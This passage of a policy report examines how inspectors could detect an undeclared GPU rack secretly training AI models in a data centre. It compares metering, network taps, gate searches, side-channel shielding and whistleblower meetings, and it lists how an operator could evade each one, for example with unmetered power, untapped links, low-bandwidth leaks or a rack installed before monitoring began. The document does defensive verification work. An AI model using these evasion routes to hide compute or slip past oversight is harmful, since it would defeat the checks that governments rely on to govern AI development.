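The undeclared rack could help hide training even without a private link. Suppose it answers customers' requests while some of the declared GPUs secretly train a model. When the verifier repeats the work, the answers match because the rack ran the right model, but the match does not show which machine produced them. A verifier using compute accounting would then attribute those answers to the declared GPUs and conclude that they had no time left for training. Repeating the work and compute accounting therefore both depend on a reliable count of the machines.

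### Blocking unlisted links

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) gives the most detailed plan for closing other routes for data out of the building. The possible routes include radio, optical fibre hidden in solid objects, sound carried through air, metal or cooling water, signals on power cables, and storage drives carried out by hand. The plan is a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based on three weeks of research.

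The most data that a noisy channel can carry per second is

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S* ÷ *N*),

where *B* is the range of frequencies in hertz, *S* is the power of the signal and *N* is the power of the noise. Metal enclosures and filters reduce *S*, and jamming raises *N*. Sensors and inspections discourage the operator from using a stronger transmitter. If the signal has a thousandth of the power of the noise, a channel 1 MHz wide can carry at most about 1,400 bits per second.

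The plan accepts leaks of a few thousand bits per second because stopping all leaks would cost far more. At 5,000 bits per second, sending out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. But an undeclared rack could still send out 54 megabytes of research results a day, or about nine million words of plain text.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' value. This excludes guards and inspections, and taking apart ten racks to look for hidden transmitters could destroy tens of millions of dollars of hardware. No prototype exists. Jamming could drown out a radio fingerprint of the same space, unless the jammer paused during measurements or the verifier subtracted the jammer's known signal.

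The table compares the proposals.

| Approach | What the verifier has to trust | How an undeclared rack could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | The meters and the estimate of utilisation | It draws power from an unmetered supply |
| Network taps | The taps and a method of analysis that does not exist yet | It uses untapped cables |
| Sampling of chips | The registry and the people who check it | Nobody registered its chips, or the sample misses them |
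| Gates and cameras | Guards, inspectors and recordings | It arrived before monitoring began, or in pieces |
| Attestation across a building | Chip makers' keys, cameras and door records | It signs nothing and avoids the cameras |
| Gateway | That no other link leaves the building | It has another link, or does declared work |
| Defences against hidden links | The enclosures, filters and sensors, and whoever inspects them | It needs only a few thousand bits per second |

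### Following one extra rack

Suppose an operator wants to add one undeclared rack to a cluster of 10,000 declared servers. The rack is the 72-GPU model described earlier, which has 18 server trays and draws up to 142 kW at full load.

**Delivery.** Guards who search every vehicle would be unlikely to miss a complete rack, so the operator might bring it in as spare parts. If each server needs one repair a year and every repair uses a new tray, about 820 trays arrive each month, and 18 more would add only 2%. The verifier could require a faulty tray to leave for every new one that arrives. But the operator could send out empty cases with genuine labels, like the replicas in the New York case, so somebody would have to open the outgoing trays. The evidence for gate monitoring comes from arms control, and missiles are harder to pass off as spare parts than server trays are. Checks on a chip's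 identity or location would not help, because the verifier has no key or fingerprint for an unlisted chip.

**Installation.** The declared servers fill 556 racks, which an inspector could count by walking through the halls. The inspector would easily notice a 557th unless it was in a hidden room or looked like other equipment. To find hidden rooms, Baker and colleagues suggest checking the data centre's design and visiting during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear facilities. They treat inspections and cameras as supplements because an operator could evade them or they cover too little. For a rack in the open, however, counting is the most direct check available. A radio fingerprint of the room might also reveal an extra rack, but this has not been tried in a working hall.

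**Power.** A panel meter would probably show the extra load, but a facility meter could miss it, and neither would register power from an unmetered supply. Baker and colleagues suggest checking for such a supply by comparing the measured power with the building's cooling equipment and the heat the building gives off. They do not say how small a discrepancy this could reveal.

**Network link.** Petrie and Aarne propose network controllers that communicate only with machines on a declared list. Each machine has a unique identity and a table of the machines it may send data to, and outsiders can check the tables for consistency. An undeclared rack would not be in any table, so the declared machines would not exchange data with it. This is still a design, and fitting it to existing clusters could be difficult because large cloud companies use their own network hardware and procedures. The controllers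 would not affect a rack that never contacts a declared machine. The operator could carry that rack's data in and its results out on drives, so guards would have to search people as well as vehicles.

Sensors and taps on declared machines do not measure an undeclared rack running on an unmetered supply, so the people who install it, repair it and use its results may be the best remaining source of evidence. Baker and colleagues propose that the operator send relevant employees to regular private meetings with the verifier, so that a whistleblower would not stand out. They consider the effectiveness of this unclear because it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Their estimates concern projects with thousands of chips and hundreds of staff, whereas a handful of people could probably look after one rack.

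### When several checks fail together

If five checks each have a 20% chance of missing an unauthorised rack and their failures are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But suppose one contractor installs all the equipment, and there is a 10% chance that the operator has bribed them. A bribed contractor could leave a gap in the cameras' view, connect the rack ahead of the meter and skip a cable when fitting the taps. The chance of missing the rack is then at least 10%, and a sixth sensor from the same contractor would hardly change it.

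Using several contractors and having them check each other's work would reduce this risk. MIRI similarly suggests unannounced inspections by teams from several organisations, with team members watching one another. Anyone who is bribed could also reveal the bribe, and Baker and colleagues point out that circumventing a technical check usually takes accomplices, any of whom might talk.

A corrupted reference is harder to fix by adding people. If an unauthorised rack is already in the building when monitoring begins, it may be included in the accepted rack count, the normal power draw, the room's radio fingerprint and the first camera images. These checks use very different physics, but all of them would then treat the rack as normal. To find it, the verifier would need a record from before the operator could influence the reference, such as the manufacturer's sales figures, or would have to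 open every rack at the start and compare the contents with the list.

A planned power cut could also disable the cameras, meters and network monitors all at once. Batteries would help, as would requiring inspectors to recount the racks after any gap in the recordings.

### What the sensors give away

A sensor good enough to check an operator's work may also reveal trade secrets. Network taps could copy parts of a model directly, and researchers have inferred features of AI models from the radio emissions of the GPUs running them. An operator might also worry that the verifier's equipment contains something for spying or sabotage.

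Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on one simple, published design for each device. The operator could scan the devices before installation and take apart a random sample. The devices would have no internet connection, and inspectors would read the records on site with the operator's staff present, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

More sensitive analysis would take place in a separate cluster. The verifier would supply and secure the cluster's computers so that the operator could not alter the results. The operator would control everything that leaves the building, so the verifier could take away little more than a pass or a fail. Only hashes leave the gateway, so it gives the verifier even less. The operator can watch the outgoing hashes through an optical splitter and controls their timing. This prevents the verifier's equipment from sending a hidden message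 alongside them.

If most alarms have innocent causes, as in the earlier examples, the verifier will often need more detail than a pass or fail result to clear an honest operator. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation first, then investigating the specific point, and demanding more intrusive checks only if doubts remain. An operator could abuse this process by claiming that every investigation threatens its secrets.

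A verifier who only wants to count machines can ask for much less data than one who wants to know what they compute. Counting trays reveals nothing about the software on them. The experiments with a probe on one GPU took about 200,000 readings a second. An average power reading once a minute reveals far less about a model, but could still show that an extra rack is drawing 142 kW from a small panel.

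The two sides may also disagree about how much the operator should know about the sensors. Baker and colleagues want open designs that both parties have examined, because secret equipment invites suspicion. MIRI suggests keeping the full sensitivity of some sensors secret, so that an operator cannot tell how faint a signal must be to escape detection. A verifier could publish the design and keep inspection times and sampling choices secret, but the operator would then know the faintest signal the sensor can detect.
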